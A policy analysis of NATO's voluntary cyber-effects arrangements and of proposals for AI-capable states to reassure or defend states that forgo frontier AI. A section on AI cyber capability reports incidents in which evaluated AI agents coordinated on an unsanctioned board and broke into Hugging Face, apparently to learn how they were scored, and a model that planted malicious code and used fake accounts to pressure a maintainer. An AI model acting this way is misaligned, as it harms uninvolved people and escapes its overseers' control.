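NATO is probably open about defence largely because the ally receiving help has more to hide than the ally giving it. Suppose intruders have shut down Latvia's hospital booking system and Latvia asks Norway for help. Latvia has to show Norwegian experts how its network is built and perhaps how badly it has been maintained, which is embarrassing, but Latvia can decide whether the help is worth it. Norway can help without revealing any access it has to foreign networks. If Latvia instead asked Norway to disable the attackers' server, Norway would risk exposing that access and would also need a legal basis for acting abroad.

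Defensive help also has limits. An ally can remove intruders from Latvia's network and still leave them able to try again the next day. Skilled defenders are scarce, and a widespread attack might keep the best ones busy at home when other allies need them.

NATO also has rapid reaction teams of its own for helping allies. Sending them requires the Council's approval, according to Crowther.

The European Union has done more to arrange help in advance. Under its Cyber Solidarity Act, adopted in 2025, it is creating an EU-funded reserve of trusted private companies to assist member states during serious attacks, following agreed procedures. Some countries outside the EU can also qualify, and Moldova has signed an agreement that will give it access. Alatalu contrasts this with NATO, which he calls "deliberately vague on thresholds" and on the resources behind collective cyber defence. But he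 expects a working EU capability to take a few years at best, and officials in several capitals told him that the capable companies they had in mind had not yet shown interest.

At the Washington summit in 2024, allies agreed to create the NATO Integrated Cyber Defence Centre. Crowther explains that NATO plans to develop it by 2028 from the centre in Mons that protects the alliance's own networks. Its purposes include protecting networks better and improving awareness of what is happening on them, according to an extract from the summit text in The Stack. Civilian, military and industry experts will work there together and advise commanders about threats. This could help SCEPVA indirectly, since planners who understand an enemy's activity can write more sensible requests. These descriptions do not give the centre authority over national offensive teams.

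### What NATO and its officials said in 2026

NATO's deputy secretary general, Radmila Shekerinska, told a conference in Munich in early 2026 that "we must impose costs on those seeking harm" and that allies had to be able to "strike back", according to The Record's *NATO must impose costs on Russia, China over cyber and hybrid attacks*. She was referring to incidents such as a failed attempt the previous December to disrupt part of Poland's energy supply.

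In May another senior NATO official, Jean-Charles Ellermann-Kingombe, was more cautious. Defence24's *NATO allies rethink cyber posture amid growing attacks* reports him saying that there was an "ongoing discussion" within the alliance about changing its cyber posture, and that NATO could impose costs on attackers in various ways. These include sanctions and public accusations, so a call to impose costs is not necessarily a call for more cyber operations.

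SCEPVA is not well suited to the attacks that worried these officials. Most Russian cyber activity against allies has stayed below the level of armed attack. At that level, the Council has often not approved any operation that a cyber effect could support. Allies would find it hard to agree unanimously to act over a disrupted railway or stolen emails. CSIS concludes that NATO alone would probably be ineffective against such attacks, because the responses would lack the consent of the whole alliance.

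At their summit in Ankara on 8 July, NATO's leaders declared that deterrence and defence rest on nuclear, conventional and missile defence capabilities, "complemented by space and cyber assets". The declaration does not mention volunteered cyber effects, which had their own sentence in the 2018 Brussels declaration. This may mean little, because the Ankara text is very short. But its list of capabilities for investment includes deep precision strike, air defence and drones, and does not single out offensive cyber tools.

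The Council was more specific five days later, on 13 July. In NATO's *Statement of condemnation by the North Atlantic Council* (2026), it condemned Russia's "persistent malicious cyber activities" and announced that NATO was "strengthening our framework to integrate cyber effects" into its work. The year before, the Council had promised more broadly to employ "the full range of capabilities", as quoted by Yeni Şafak.

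The framework is almost certainly SCEPVA, or includes it, but public reports do not explain what NATO changed. In 2018 the leaders spoke of integrating effects into operations and missions. In 2026 the Council added "activities", according to Rasquinho's Turkish account, *NATO'dan Rusya'nın siber faaliyetlerine kınama* (2026). The added word might mean that NATO wants to use volunteered effects in its peacetime work as well, which would fit the officials' talk of imposing costs. NATO might equally have chosen a looser phrase for a press statement.

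The Council issued its statement after France accused Russia's security service, the FSB, of coordinating cyberattacks on at least ten European countries. The targets included ministries, companies and Poland's railways. France announced sanctions on nine people and four organisations, and several governments summoned Russian ambassadors, according to Digi.no's *Nato fordømmer russiske dataangrep*. Romania said it was among the countries affected (Popescu, 2026, *Romania condemns Russian-linked cyberattacks targeting EU and NATO allies*). If any ally also responded with a cyber operation, it did so secretly.

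Crowther's Atlantic Council assessment, published on 1 July, suggests that offensive operations remained under national control. Crowther considers some allies' weak cyber forces one of NATO's two greatest cyber problems; the other is attacks by criminals and states.

He also reports that allies updated their Cyber Defence Pledge in 2026 to require security assessments of critical infrastructure, notification of incidents within 24 hours and participation in joint exercises. If his account is right, allies have accepted firmer duties to protect their own networks while leaving offensive contributions optional.

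### Stronger national forces, but no clear new offers

No ally appears to have publicly added, widened or withdrawn an offer to NATO since 2019, when the count stood at nine, though allies may have done so privately. The original offers were also vague enough that an ally could contribute far more or far less without revising its offer.

National policies have changed more visibly. The Dutch defence ministry announced in October 2025 that it was moving from reactive to proactive operations. It wanted to eliminate hacker groups before they could attack the Netherlands "or its allies", and was already infiltrating the groups' systems, according to CEPA. This is close to an offer of help, but the Netherlands would choose the targets and act on its own authority, so a NATO commander could not count on Dutch help any more than before.

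Poland was not among the nine, but the head of its cyber command, General Karol Molenda, acknowledged at Defence24's conference in May 2026 that it has offensive teams ready to act if politicians decide to use them. He declined to confirm whether they had carried out any operations. In November 2025, Italy's defence minister proposed a new cyber force that would start with 1,200 to 1,500 people and grow to 5,000. CSIS notes that all the major NATO and EU countries now have working cyber commands. The number of possible contributors has therefore grown, even if the number of public offers has not.

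The European Commission has taken up a similar idea. In a December 2025 defence paper, quoted by CSIS, it called for "a voluntary support scheme for offensive cyber capabilities" to be developed with EU member states, but it did not explain how the scheme would work.

### When the strongest contributor may decline

The United States has the most cyber capability to offer through SCEPVA, but European allies can no longer assume that it will do so. CSIS describes the allies' offensive capabilities as a "cyber umbrella" that depends largely on the United States. Britain and France have their own nuclear weapons to back up America's, but Klimburg thinks experts generally consider European cyber forces far less sophisticated than American ones.

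A leaked American plan illustrates the difference in scale. Under the Obama administration, the United States prepared a cyber campaign called Nitro Zeus that could have crippled Iran's critical infrastructure. The preparations cost "millions, maybe billions", according to a source quoted by Klimburg. A European ally that began similar work after an American refusal would be years behind.

The American role in NATO is shrinking, for example in conventional forces. The United States has withdrawn units from the pool of forces that allies make available for NATO's plans, and European allies and Canada have declared many more of their own. By July 2026 they had filled almost 90% of the resulting gap in air defence, according to NATO officials cited in *NATO After Ankara* (2026), an analysis from ICDS, the Estonian think tank that also published Alatalu's paper.

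NATO could measure that gap because allies declare their air-defence units. If the United States withdrew ten batteries, planners would know what to ask other allies for. The United States published no such baseline for its cyber offer. It could move its best operators from Russian networks to Chinese ones without announcing it, and NATO might find out only when a commander's request went unanswered. By then other allies would have little time to gain their own access to Russian networks.

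As a member of the North Atlantic Council, the United States can also block a NATO operation, and with it the normal route for other allies to contribute cyber effects. ICDS argues that a more European NATO must let its European members act without an American veto when the United States cannot or will not take part. NATO has no procedure for this, and the United States would have to agree to one. European allies could still act together outside NATO, but they might have to do so without its headquarters and planning staff.

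Political mistrust adds to the difficulty. Before the Ankara summit, President Trump again threatened to take control of Greenland, which is part of the Danish kingdom. Jensen had expected Denmark to confide in the Americans, if in anyone. A Danish government worried about American intentions would have reason to share less, and might hesitate to provide an American SACEUR with a cyber effect that exposed Danish access to a foreign network.

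CSIS proposes a European Cyber Operations Group of perhaps half a dozen countries that trust each other. They would share computing facilities, warn each other about overlapping operations and build offensive capabilities together. The group would supply cyber effects to NATO through SCEPVA in wartime, and respond in peacetime to attacks that NATO was too divided to answer. Its members would present each operation as a joint one, to make it harder for Russia to single one out for retaliation.

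A shortage of skilled people would limit such a group, though perhaps less than it seems. Klimburg recommends hiring small numbers of very good operators, and notes that the Russian groups that hacked the US Democratic Party in 2016 reportedly used only about a dozen programmers. Some experts also believe that small and medium-sized countries could build enough offensive capability for minimal deterrence without matching the United States.

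Under the proposal, a NATO commander whose request the United States had turned down could then ask the Europeans, but each government in the group would still decide for itself whether to use its offensive capabilities.

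## AI cyber capability and proposals to reassure restraining states, 2025 to 2026

European allies would need skilled people and years of preparation to make up for missing American cyber operations. AI has reduced the need for both, at least in the search for software flaws. A state with frontier AI could now help a weaker state by finding flaws in its software and writing fixes before an attacker finds the same flaws, or by breaking into the attacker's systems to stop the attack.

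### Finding flaws and fixing them

By mid-November 2026, the number of software vulnerabilities recorded that year had passed 100,000, more than twice the total for 2025. Clubic's *Twice as many security flaws recorded in 2026 as in 2025* (November 2026) reports that the security firm VulnCheck attributes most of the increase to AI. The share that attackers exploit stayed near 1.4%, so the number exploited also more than doubled, to about 1,400.

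Large companies have also sped up their repairs. Microsoft fixed over 1,400 flaws in October, more than in any earlier full year, and credited language models for the volume, according to Krebs on Security (*Microsoft Patches More Than 1,400 Security Flaws*, October 2026). But Microsoft has large engineering teams and can send updates straight to its customers, while much of the world's software depends on people with far fewer resources.

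The public ledger of Glasswing, Anthropic's programme for finding software flaws with AI, shows many more flaws reported than fixed. VulnCheck counted 217 marked as fixed and another 4,866 that Anthropic had reported to the software's maintainers, which means about 4% were fixed, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *Anthropic's Glasswing Finds Many Security Flaws Yet Delivers Few Fixes* (November 2026). VulnCheck was writing as a critic, and some of the reports may be too recent to have been dealt with. Still, a maintainer has to confirm each flaw, write a repair and check that it breaks nothing else. Then a hospital or power company has to install it, sometimes on equipment that it can't easily switch off.

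A restraining state could therefore receive a long, accurate list of the flaws in its power grid and be hardly any safer for months. Help with repairs might be worth more to it than help finding the flaws. Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025), in *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, expect a dangerous period of this kind. They think it may eventually be possible to harden all critical infrastructure against cyberattack, but that AI will probably be able to attack it before AI has finished hardening it.

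AI systems have also broken into real networks, though not on a government's orders. In July 2026, OpenAI agents taking part in a cybersecurity evaluation broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. The evaluation group METR found that about 1,200 supposedly isolated agents had been communicating on an unsanctioned message board, and that about 700 of them joined the attack. According to METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration...* (August 2026), their main motive seems to have been to learn how the evaluation was scored.

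Britain's AI Security Institute had a similar incident the same month while testing Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5. The model submitted malicious code to a real software project and created fake accounts to pressure the project's maintainer. The institute says no harm resulted. *Investigating alignment failures in AISI's incident* (October 2026) reports that when the institute later replayed the scenario and told the model that the target was a real, unrelated person, the model did not attack less often. Newer Claude models attacked less.

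These incidents are good evidence of ability, but they also make that ability harder to promise to others. A government that sent such agents to disable one hostile server would need to know that they would stop at that server. In an armed conflict, the ban on code with uncontrollable effects would also apply to them.

### If flaws stop being scarce

Jensen's case for withholding details from allies depends heavily on flaws being hard to replace, but finding a new one may now be fairly cheap. *Discovering cryptographic weaknesses with Claude*, published by Anthropic in July 2026, describes how a model working with one researcher found an attack on HAWK, a proposed American standard for digital signatures that quantum computers could not forge. The attack effectively halved the strength of HAWK's keys. Experts had reviewed the scheme for two years without finding it, while the model needed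 60 hours and about $100,000. HAWK was not yet in use, and a published design is easier to study than the software of an enemy's command post. But a defence ministry that could replace a lost flaw at anything like that price would have less reason to save its best ones, so it could use them for a partner more readily and tell the partner more about how the operation worked.

However, a large supply of flaws would not be enough for it to carry out many operations. Attackers leave nearly 99% of recorded flaws unused, presumably because many are hard to exploit or are in software that nobody wants to attack. The Danish team in the invented raid on the coastal depot also had a year's hidden presence in the command post and a good understanding of how it worked, which a model cannot produce on request. If the raid exposed that presence, new flaws might help the team get back in but would not recover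 the intelligence lost in the meantime.

An adversary can also use AI to find flaws in its own software. A flaw that a spy service might once have kept secret for years could be fixed in a routine update next month. Cyber tools would then be easier to replace but would stop working sooner, which favours using them soon or reporting the flaws for repair. The most important secrets would be the model that finds the flaws, and any access to the target or knowledge of it that took people a long time to build up.

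This help is also awkward for the state receiving it. Suppose an American team uses AI to find 5,000 flaws in the Estonian health service's software, and the Estonians fix 4% of them in the first months. The Americans then hold a list of about 4,800 possible ways in. Allies already face this problem when they let foreign experts into a damaged network, but AI makes the list much longer. The receiving state would want to know who kept the list and whether they might use it.

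### Governments do not own the strongest models

A government can order its cyber command to act, but the best AI models belong to companies. Anthropic's current flagship has two versions built on the same underlying model. Claude Fable 5.2 is generally available and has strong safeguards against misuse in cybersecurity and biology. Organisations working on cybersecurity or biomedical research can apply for the other version, Mythos 5.2, according to Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (November 2026). Axios, in *Anthropic, OpenAI employees fear models are too unsafe to release* (November 2026), reported that both companies also have internal models that are far more powerful than their public ones and have been hard to contain or control in tests. A government that promised protection by its country's best AI might be unable to obtain that AI.

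One way for a state to get AI capability is by contract. In 2025 the Pentagon made awards with a ceiling of $200 million to Anthropic, Google, OpenAI and xAI. But a supplier may want conditions. Anthropic sought assurances that the military would not use Claude for autonomous weapons or for mass surveillance of Americans, and the government refused any restrictions. The Pentagon then designated the company a supply-chain risk. A federal appeals court upheld the designation by two votes to one on 25 September 2026, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic asks the full appeals court to rehear its Pentagon case* (October 2026).

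The majority accepted the government's argument that Anthropic's ability to influence its own models was a security risk, as the law firm Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer explains in *Supply Chain Risk Designation Upheld* (November 2026). In August, a federal court in California had ruled that a parallel designation under a different law was unconstitutional retaliation for the company's speech. Anthropic asked the full appeals court to rehear the case, but the majority's ruling still stood in mid-November.

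Anthropic's conditions resemble the caveats that governments attach to troops they lend to NATO, but the Pentagon, unlike NATO, would not plan around them. It is not obvious that either condition would have stopped the United States from using Claude to defend another country's networks. But a restraining state counting on such a defence could have lost the model because of a dispute in which it had no part. The court's reasoning should also worry that state, because if a company's control over its model is a danger to the Pentagon, it is at least as dangerous to a foreign government that has no contract with the company.

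The US government has only limited power to compel AI companies. Belfield (2024), in *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI*, points out that the Defense Production Act, the main law Washington might rely on, is built around making companies fill government orders before any others. The Act could give the Pentagon priority access to a service that a company already sells. It is much less clear whether it could make a company build a version without safeguards, or operate one on behalf of foreigners. Belfield expects the government to want willing partners. Buying the companies would cost trillions of dollars, and seizing them would bring lawsuits and political opposition.

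In *Demonstrating Restraint*, a study of how Washington could reassure its adversaries about AI, Patell and Guest (2026) give three reasons why the line between company and government may matter less than it seems. The government can buy capabilities from independent companies, the two may grow closer, and adversaries may assume they are already close. Chinese military researchers, for example, treated Google DeepMind's success at the board game Go as an extension of American state power. That assumption would help an American promise to deter attackers, but it wouldn't help anyone keep the promise if the company refused.

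Access is less assured for allied governments. Britain's institute tested Mythos 5 with its cyber safeguards off, according to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (October 2026), so a friendly government can obtain a model in a form that ordinary customers cannot. But that access was for testing, and there appear to be no public terms for an allied government that wanted to use such a model in its own cyber operations. If that government used the model through a company's servers, the company could cut off its access, perhaps on Washington's instructions. Britain might then need an American supplier's agreement to help a restraining state, even if it had excellent operators and sincerely wanted to help.

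### Promises not to harm

Researchers noticed early that states would want reassurance before they gave up AI. Barnett and Scher (2025) included "mechanisms for credible non-aggression or benefit sharing" in *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction*, the Machine Intelligence Research Institute's list of about 400 research questions. They were considering how rivals that threatened to sabotage each other's AI projects might move to an agreement with verification. Most work since then has dealt with non-aggression.

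Patell and Guest ask how the United States could convince other countries that it would not use powerful AI to threaten their survival, even if it gained an overwhelming advantage. They focus mainly on adversaries that might otherwise attack first. A small restraining state can't threaten a preventive war, so Washington would have less to gain from reassuring it. But it could still refuse to sign an agreement. The methods of reassurance would be much the same.

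The simplest proposal is a public promise, since breaking it would damage a government's reputation. Spending money to show good faith works badly, because an aggressive government would spend it too, and would gain even more than a peaceful one from keeping its rivals calm until it was ready. A deposit that the United States could lose is more promising. The United States could keep many of its AI chips in a country outside its control and use them remotely, and the host could seize or destroy them if the United States broke its word.

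All these methods face what Patell and Guest call the power shift problem. A deposit or a reputation that matters today may look trivial to a country that AI has made far richer and stronger, and that country might be able to take its chips back by force. Intentions can also change when the people in office do. The deposit also has practical difficulties, since nobody knows how large it should be or when the United States should get it back.

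Developers could also make the AI unable or unwilling to help with an attack, for example by writing respect for other countries' sovereignty into the document that sets out how a model should behave. This would be a useful signal, but users still find ways to make models do forbidden things. Outsiders would also have to confirm that every known model had the restriction, and that no secret models existed without it.

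Patell and Guest also consider weapons that could act only in response to aggression. A cyber version would be hard to specify, since defence can involve breaking into foreign servers. An AI model that refused every intrusion would reassure neighbouring states but could not be used for that kind of defence, while one that allowed some intrusions would need to recognise whether a request for help was honest. A state that made a stronger promise not to harm might therefore be less able to help others.

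They do not claim that any single measure would be enough. More hopefully, they argue that adversaries are uncertain how much advantage AI will bring, who will get it and what that country will want. If so, partial reassurance may suffice, and it may need to last only until others catch up. A restraining state could not rely on catching up, because it would have agreed not to.

In *Part III*, the last of three reports on governing AI through its chips, Aarne and Petrie (2025) propose building the promise into hardware. Each AI chip would carry a second, tamper-resistant processor that could prove to outsiders what the chip had been doing, or block uses the rules prohibited. The rules could change only if all participating states, or a large share of them, cryptographically signed the new version, so a government could not drop them overnight the way it could drop a policy.

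Governments would first have to trust the chips. Aarne and Petrie suggest shared designs, international staff in the factories and detailed tests on a random sample of finished devices. Testing one device in every thousand would have about a 63% chance of finding at least one of 1,000 compromised devices. They also propose other checks, so that a cheat would have to get past several.

With such chips, a leading state could give what Aarne and Petrie call a sovereignty guarantee. It could promise not to develop technology that undermined other countries' nuclear deterrents. This would mostly protect nuclear powers and states under a nuclear umbrella, and over the long term it might require monitoring the country's entire research effort. Or it could promise not to deploy powerful non-nuclear weapons that threatened others, which would also protect states without nuclear cover. A chip might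 then verify, for example, that a drone's AI would refuse to take part in an offensive. Aarne and Petrie describe this as among the most speculative ideas in their report.

It would probably be harder still for cyber operations. They acknowledge that misuse often depends on how someone uses the result of a computation, which the chip cannot detect. The same search for flaws in a power company's software could help an engineer repair them or an officer exploit them.

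They also warn that a state which accepted a sovereignty guarantee and let others race ahead could be at a huge economic and technological disadvantage by the time an unforeseen weapon appeared. They therefore expect lagging states to use their bargaining power early to ask for a share in the technology. Leading states would much rather give the guarantee.

Scher and colleagues propose the most specific promise about cyberattacks. As an early step towards their agreement, the United States and China would jointly adopt a "No First Use" policy for AI-driven cyberattacks on critical infrastructure, including power grids, banks, hospitals and election systems. They present this step as part of one hypothetical path, and do not specify whether the policy would cover attacks on other countries. The policy would be difficult to enforce because victims often struggle to prove who attacked them,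 let alone whether the attacker used AI.

### Shared benefits

Belfield's four-part proposal, written in 2024 and posted in July 2025, offers access to the technology. Governments would regulate the largest training runs at home. An International AI Agency would set common standards and check compliance, as the International Atomic Energy Agency does for nuclear power. Under a Secure Chips Agreement, only countries that met those standards could import large quantities of the best AI chips. The United States, its allies and the leading companies would build frontier AI together in a public-private partnership.

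Allied governments would pay part of the cost and get access to the models in return. Their people might use a model through the partnership's own servers, or the partnership might send the model to a licensed company or agency in each country, which could adapt it for local needs. The second arrangement would suit national cyber defence better, because the ally would have the model in its own country. The model would still be monitored to prevent copying or dangerous modifications, and some changes a cyber unit wanted might count as dangerous.

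Belfield compares the partnership to the F-35 fighter programme, which the United States led and allies joined at different levels. He expects Washington to consult its partners but make the decisions alone. Partners could protect themselves by complaining or leaving. Some would have real leverage, such as the Netherlands, which has the only maker of the most advanced chipmaking machines, and Taiwan, which makes most of the chips. A restraining state with nothing comparable could expect less attention from Washington.

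He acknowledges the drawbacks. Critics could attack the chip agreement, as they do the nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty, for dividing countries into those that are allowed to have a dangerous technology and those that are not. The agreement would also encourage smuggling and could increase tension with China, which the partnership would exclude for fear of espionage. Most of the intended partners already have American defence commitments. Apart from the chance to buy chips, the proposal offers much less to a restraining state outside that group.

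Aarne and Petrie consider a stronger form of sharing as one of several ways to preserve the balance of power. A leading state would send its best model to other countries' chips. The recipients could use it privately but could not copy it or remove its safeguards, and the sender could not take it back. Recipients would therefore not need anyone's consent in a crisis, as they would under any voluntary promise of help. Using hardware alone to force a state to share would be technically hard without a trusted third party, so they think governments would more likely rely on an expectation of sharing, backed by other means. Leading states would also give up much of their advantage, and a model with locked cyber safeguards might refuse some of the work that defenders most needed.

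Another of their options is a mutual veto, in which each bloc could switch off much of the others' AI computing power. They do not expect anyone to use it regularly, but it would give lagging states a way to make leading ones slow down or share. A restraining state would gain bargaining power, but switching off an ally's data centres would not restore its own hospitals if hackers shut them down.

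The agreement drafted by Scher and colleagues would reward members with continued, supervised access to chips. Sales between members would normally be approved, while sales to outsiders would normally be refused. Chipmaking equipment would be harder to obtain. The Executive Council, initially only the United States and China, would have to agree to each transfer, even to members, because a country might otherwise join, build factories and leave.

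### Promises to help

Under that draft, the United States and China would also be restraining states. No member could train a model with more than 10<sup>24</sup> arithmetic operations, slightly less than some well-known models from 2025 used, and inspectors would have to approve training runs above 10<sup>22</sup>. Any cluster more powerful than 16 of Nvidia's H100 chips, which together cost about $500,000 in 2025, would have to be in a monitored facility.

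This would not make the members equal. The draft mainly restricts training and research, so members could keep running existing models. A country that entered the agreement with a model like Mythos 5.2 could presumably keep using it to find flaws in software, while a country without one could not train its own. Scher and colleagues accept that if models that are dangerous to use already exist, governments will have to control their use too, which would require more invasive measures. The 2026 evidence suggests that existing models may already be dangerous enough in cyberattacks to require such controls, if not capable of causing the human extinction that Scher and colleagues are trying to prevent.

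They come closest to offering protection when they suggest encouraging other states to join "with benefits such as security and access to AI infrastructure". They explain the infrastructure in some detail, but not who would provide the security, against which threats, or what would happen if the provider declined.

Article XII of their draft looks more like NATO's arrangement. It would allow any member to take "Protective Actions" with its own forces, including cyber operations to sabotage AI development and military strikes on data centres. The acting state would decide for itself whether to act and would stay in command, and other members would agree not to retaliate. The acting state would have to explain its purpose publicly as soon as security allowed, and the Executive Council would review the action. In NATO, the North Atlantic Council normally has to approve the wider operation beforehand,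 so the draft leaves even more to national discretion in this respect.

But these actions may serve only to stop someone from building superintelligence. If criminals or a hostile state used existing AI to shut down a member's banks, Article XII would give nobody a reason to intervene. The member could itself become a target if another state had credible evidence that it was secretly developing prohibited AI.

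A restraining state that felt unprotected might want to leave an agreement to limit AI. In a July 2026 workshop paper, *International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI*, Finke considers how states could relax such an agreement or withdraw from it. He assumes that China and all NATO members have signed, that they cannot switch off each other's chips, and that they comply mainly to protect their reputations. He recommends limits for a fixed period, during which a new organisation would work out the conditions for safe development. States would have the right to withdraw in extraordinary circumstances.

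Finke suggests four months' notice for withdrawal, about as long as the fastest construction of a frontier data centre has taken so far, so that the leading signatories can stay ahead if an outsider starts to catch up. The right to withdraw would be less useful to a country far behind. He puts the United States about seven months ahead of China, and most other states would start much further back. Even at record speed, a country that gave notice after a cyberattack would have built a data centre after four months but would not yet have a frontier model.

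Scher and colleagues would make leaving even harder. A departing state would give a year's notice and, during that year, hand over or disable its large chip clusters and chipmaking equipment. A state that left because nobody had defended it would therefore have less AI capacity than before, and it would still be subject to Protective Actions.

None of these proposals appears to suggest that AI-capable states should volunteer to defend restraining ones with national means under national control, perhaps because they address other problems. Scher and colleagues want everyone to stop, Patell and Guest want to avoid a war between major powers, and Belfield is mostly concerned with countries the United States already protects. The table categorises what each proposal would offer.

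| Proposal | Promise not to harm | Promise to help | Shared benefits | A limit the authors acknowledge |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Aarne and Petrie | Sovereignty guarantees verified through chips | None | Shared models, or a veto over others' computing power | Unforeseen weapons are very hard to rule out |
| Belfield | Some reassurance for adversaries through shared information | None specific to restraining states | Chips for compliant states and models for partners | The United States would probably make the decisions |
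| Scher and colleagues | No first use of AI-driven cyberattacks on critical infrastructure, as an early step | "Security" as an inducement, without details | Supervised access to chips | Governments lack the political will |
| Patell and Guest | Public promises, deposits and restrictions on models | None | Mostly incidental, such as medical advances | A much stronger state may no longer care about the cost |
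| Finke | None | None | Later relaxation of the limits | States may disagree about whether a withdrawal is legitimate |

A promise to defend others could also become a pretext for attack, which is the risk that the promises not to harm are meant to reduce. Patell and Guest note that the United States partly justified its 2025 air strikes on Iran as helping another nation to defend itself. They warn that a state with overwhelming AI could use the same argument to justify crushing an adversary.

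## A voluntary AI defence pledge on NATO's terms

AI-capable states could promise to defend states that agree not to develop frontier AI, on much the same terms as SCEPVA. No government has offered to do so, and the pledge described here is a thought experiment. In it, Sri Lanka, which belongs to no military alliance, has agreed not to develop frontier AI. Five AI-capable states (the pledgers) have each said publicly that they would help it against cyberattacks. The table compares their draft pledge with the NATO rules it copies.

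| Question | SCEPVA | Draft AI pledge |
|---|---|---|
| Who pledges? | Any NATO member that chooses to | Any AI-capable state that chooses to, in a public statement it can withdraw |
| Who may ask? | A NATO commander, normally within an operation that the Council has approved | Any restraining state that is keeping its promise not to build frontier AI |
| What triggers a request? | The need for an effect beyond the networks NATO may enter | A cyberattack, under way or clearly in preparation, that threatens essential services |
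| What does the helper deliver? | A cyber effect | Flaws found and fixed, monitoring, computing power, or action against the attacker |
| Who commands? | The contributing ally | The pledger, which keeps control of its people, tools and AI models |
| Whose law applies? | International law and the contributing ally's own law | The same, plus the restraining state's law for work inside its networks |
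| What does the helper disclose? | Enough for NATO to fit the effect into its plans | The expected result, its timing and any flaws it finds in the restraining state's systems, but not its methods or its reasons for refusing |

Most of the changes follow from who makes the request. A NATO commander requests a cyber effect to support an operation, whereas Sri Lanka would ask for help because its electricity substations were failing. In that respect, the draft is closer to NATO's voluntary help for members under cyberattack.

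The "essential services" trigger is a compromise. If Sri Lanka could ask for help only after an armed attack, the pledge would not cover most cyberattacks on small countries, but if it could ask after any intrusion, its requests would be so frequent that the pledgers might stop responding. Officials may disagree about which services are essential, but they can at least check whether a service such as electricity is working.

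The condition that Sri Lanka must be keeping its own promise could cause more trouble. A pledger that wanted to refuse could accuse Sri Lanka of secretly training a forbidden model, and nobody could settle this during the attack. It would be safer for the inspectors of the wider AI agreement to decide in advance, perhaps once a year, whether Sri Lanka qualifies.

The duty to report flaws is stricter than anything in SCEPVA. Without it, a pledger might find a flaw in Sri Lanka's software and keep it secret for its own spies to use. Governments have been slow to disclose flaws even at home. Jensen notes that American authorities waited years to tell American organisations about flaws that they had left exposed after the CIA lost control of some of its cyber tools in 2016.

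### Nothing underneath the pledge

The two arrangements differ most in what supports them. NATO's offers are backed by Article 5 and a standing Council. Suppose every capable ally refused to disable a server being used to attack Estonia. If the operation against Estonia counted as an armed attack, each ally would still owe it help of some kind. If the operation was less severe, Estonia could request consultations under Article 4 of the treaty, which covers threats to a member's security. NATO's 2020 cyber doctrine, *AJP-3.20*, lists these consultations among the possible responses to malicious activity below the level of an armed attack.

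If all five pledgers turned Sri Lanka down, it would have no alliance to fall back on.

The Council and its staff also do practical work that Sri Lanka would have to do itself. While its substations were failing, Sri Lankan officials would have to phone five governments and agree with each on the legal basis, secrecy and who could log in to which systems. If two pledgers agreed to help, someone would need to make sure that one team didn't delete evidence the other was studying.

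The UN Security Council might seem a natural substitute, and it has tried something similar for nuclear weapons. In April 1995 it adopted resolution 984, *Security assurances*, for states without nuclear weapons that had joined the Non-Proliferation Treaty (NPT). According to a United Nations summary, the Council recognised their interest in receiving assurances that it and its nuclear-armed permanent members would act immediately if anyone attacked or threatened those states with nuclear weapons.

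The Security Council only "welcomes the intention expressed by certain states" to provide or support immediate assistance, which falls short of a duty to help. The phrase is quoted in a 1995 report archived by the Federation of American Scientists (FAS). China promised only to take action within the Council, according to its statement in Export Law Blog's *Security Assurances*. Each of the five permanent members has a veto, so any of them that launched a nuclear attack could have blocked the Council's help. The United States and China, the two leading AI powers, both have that veto, which makes the Council a poor guarantor against either of them.

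### What the pledgers could deliver

Help with finding and fixing flaws is the easiest kind to promise, because companies already provide it to governments. OpenAI gives NATO's communications agency access to advanced cybersecurity models, and NATO has used up to 300 billion tokens (the fragments of text that a model reads and writes) a month, according to OpenAI's *Strengthening NATO and allied cyber defenses with AI*. OpenAI says its wider programme for trusted defenders covers software review, suspicious activity and the testing of fixes. The token figure doesn't measure how much safer NATO's networks became, but NATO's use of the models does show that a large organisation can get this kind of help as a service, without receiving the model itself.

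A pledger could buy the same service for Sri Lanka. It would do the most good months before an attack, when engineers have time to install repairs, so the draft's emergency trigger is a poor fit. Sri Lanka should also be able to ask for repairs when there is no emergency.

Monitoring would mean letting a pledger's AI watch Sri Lankan networks for signs of intruders. This might catch an attack early, but it could also reveal to a foreign government a great deal about who talks to whom in Colombo. Sri Lanka could limit the monitoring to systems that hold few secrets, such as the controls of its power grid.

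Computing power would be useful if an attack had knocked out Sri Lanka's data centres, or if the country had a defensive model but too few chips to run it widely. Pledgers would probably offer remote use of their machines. Large shipments of chips would undermine the AI agreement, since many of the chips that run a model can also train one.

Action against the attacker is the closest to SCEPVA and the hardest to deliver. A pledger would face the same problems of access, attribution and law as NATO allies. Whether the action was "defensive" would also be open to dispute. Aarne and Petrie face the same difficulty with physical weapons when they ask which strikes on an adversary's forces, inside the adversary's territory, would still count as defence.

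Pledgers would therefore probably offer repairs fairly readily but rarely offer to act against attackers, which is roughly the opposite of what SCEPVA is known for.

### When every pledger depends on one model

Five pledges are less useful than they seem if one event can cancel them all. Something close to this happened on 12 June 2026, when the US commerce secretary, Howard Lutnick, ordered Anthropic to suspend access to its Fable 5 and Mythos 5 models for "any foreign national", according to *Gatekeeping the Frontier*, a commentary from the London defence think tank RUSI. The order also covered Anthropic's own foreign employees.

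The letter arrived at 5:21 p.m. Washington time, according to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access* (2026). The company disabled both models for all customers to make sure it complied. It understood that the government had learned of a way around Fable 5's safeguards, but said the demonstration it saw showed only a few minor, known flaws.

The government restored access in stages. Some American companies got Mythos back on 26 June (Albergotti and Smith, 2026, *US releases powerful Anthropic model Mythos to some US companies*). The Commerce Department lifted the export limits four days later, after a review (Miller, 2026, *Trump administration lifts Claude Mythos 5, Fable 5 export restrictions*).

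If hackers had attacked Sri Lanka on 13 June, any foreign pledger that relied on Mythos 5 could not have used it, even if its government wanted to help. The order in which access returned is also discouraging. A pledger may protect its own companies first, and few voters would blame it for doing so.

The pledgers could still have offered help, though it would have been worse. Anthropic's other models kept working, and the company said that publicly available models from other developers could find the same flaws.

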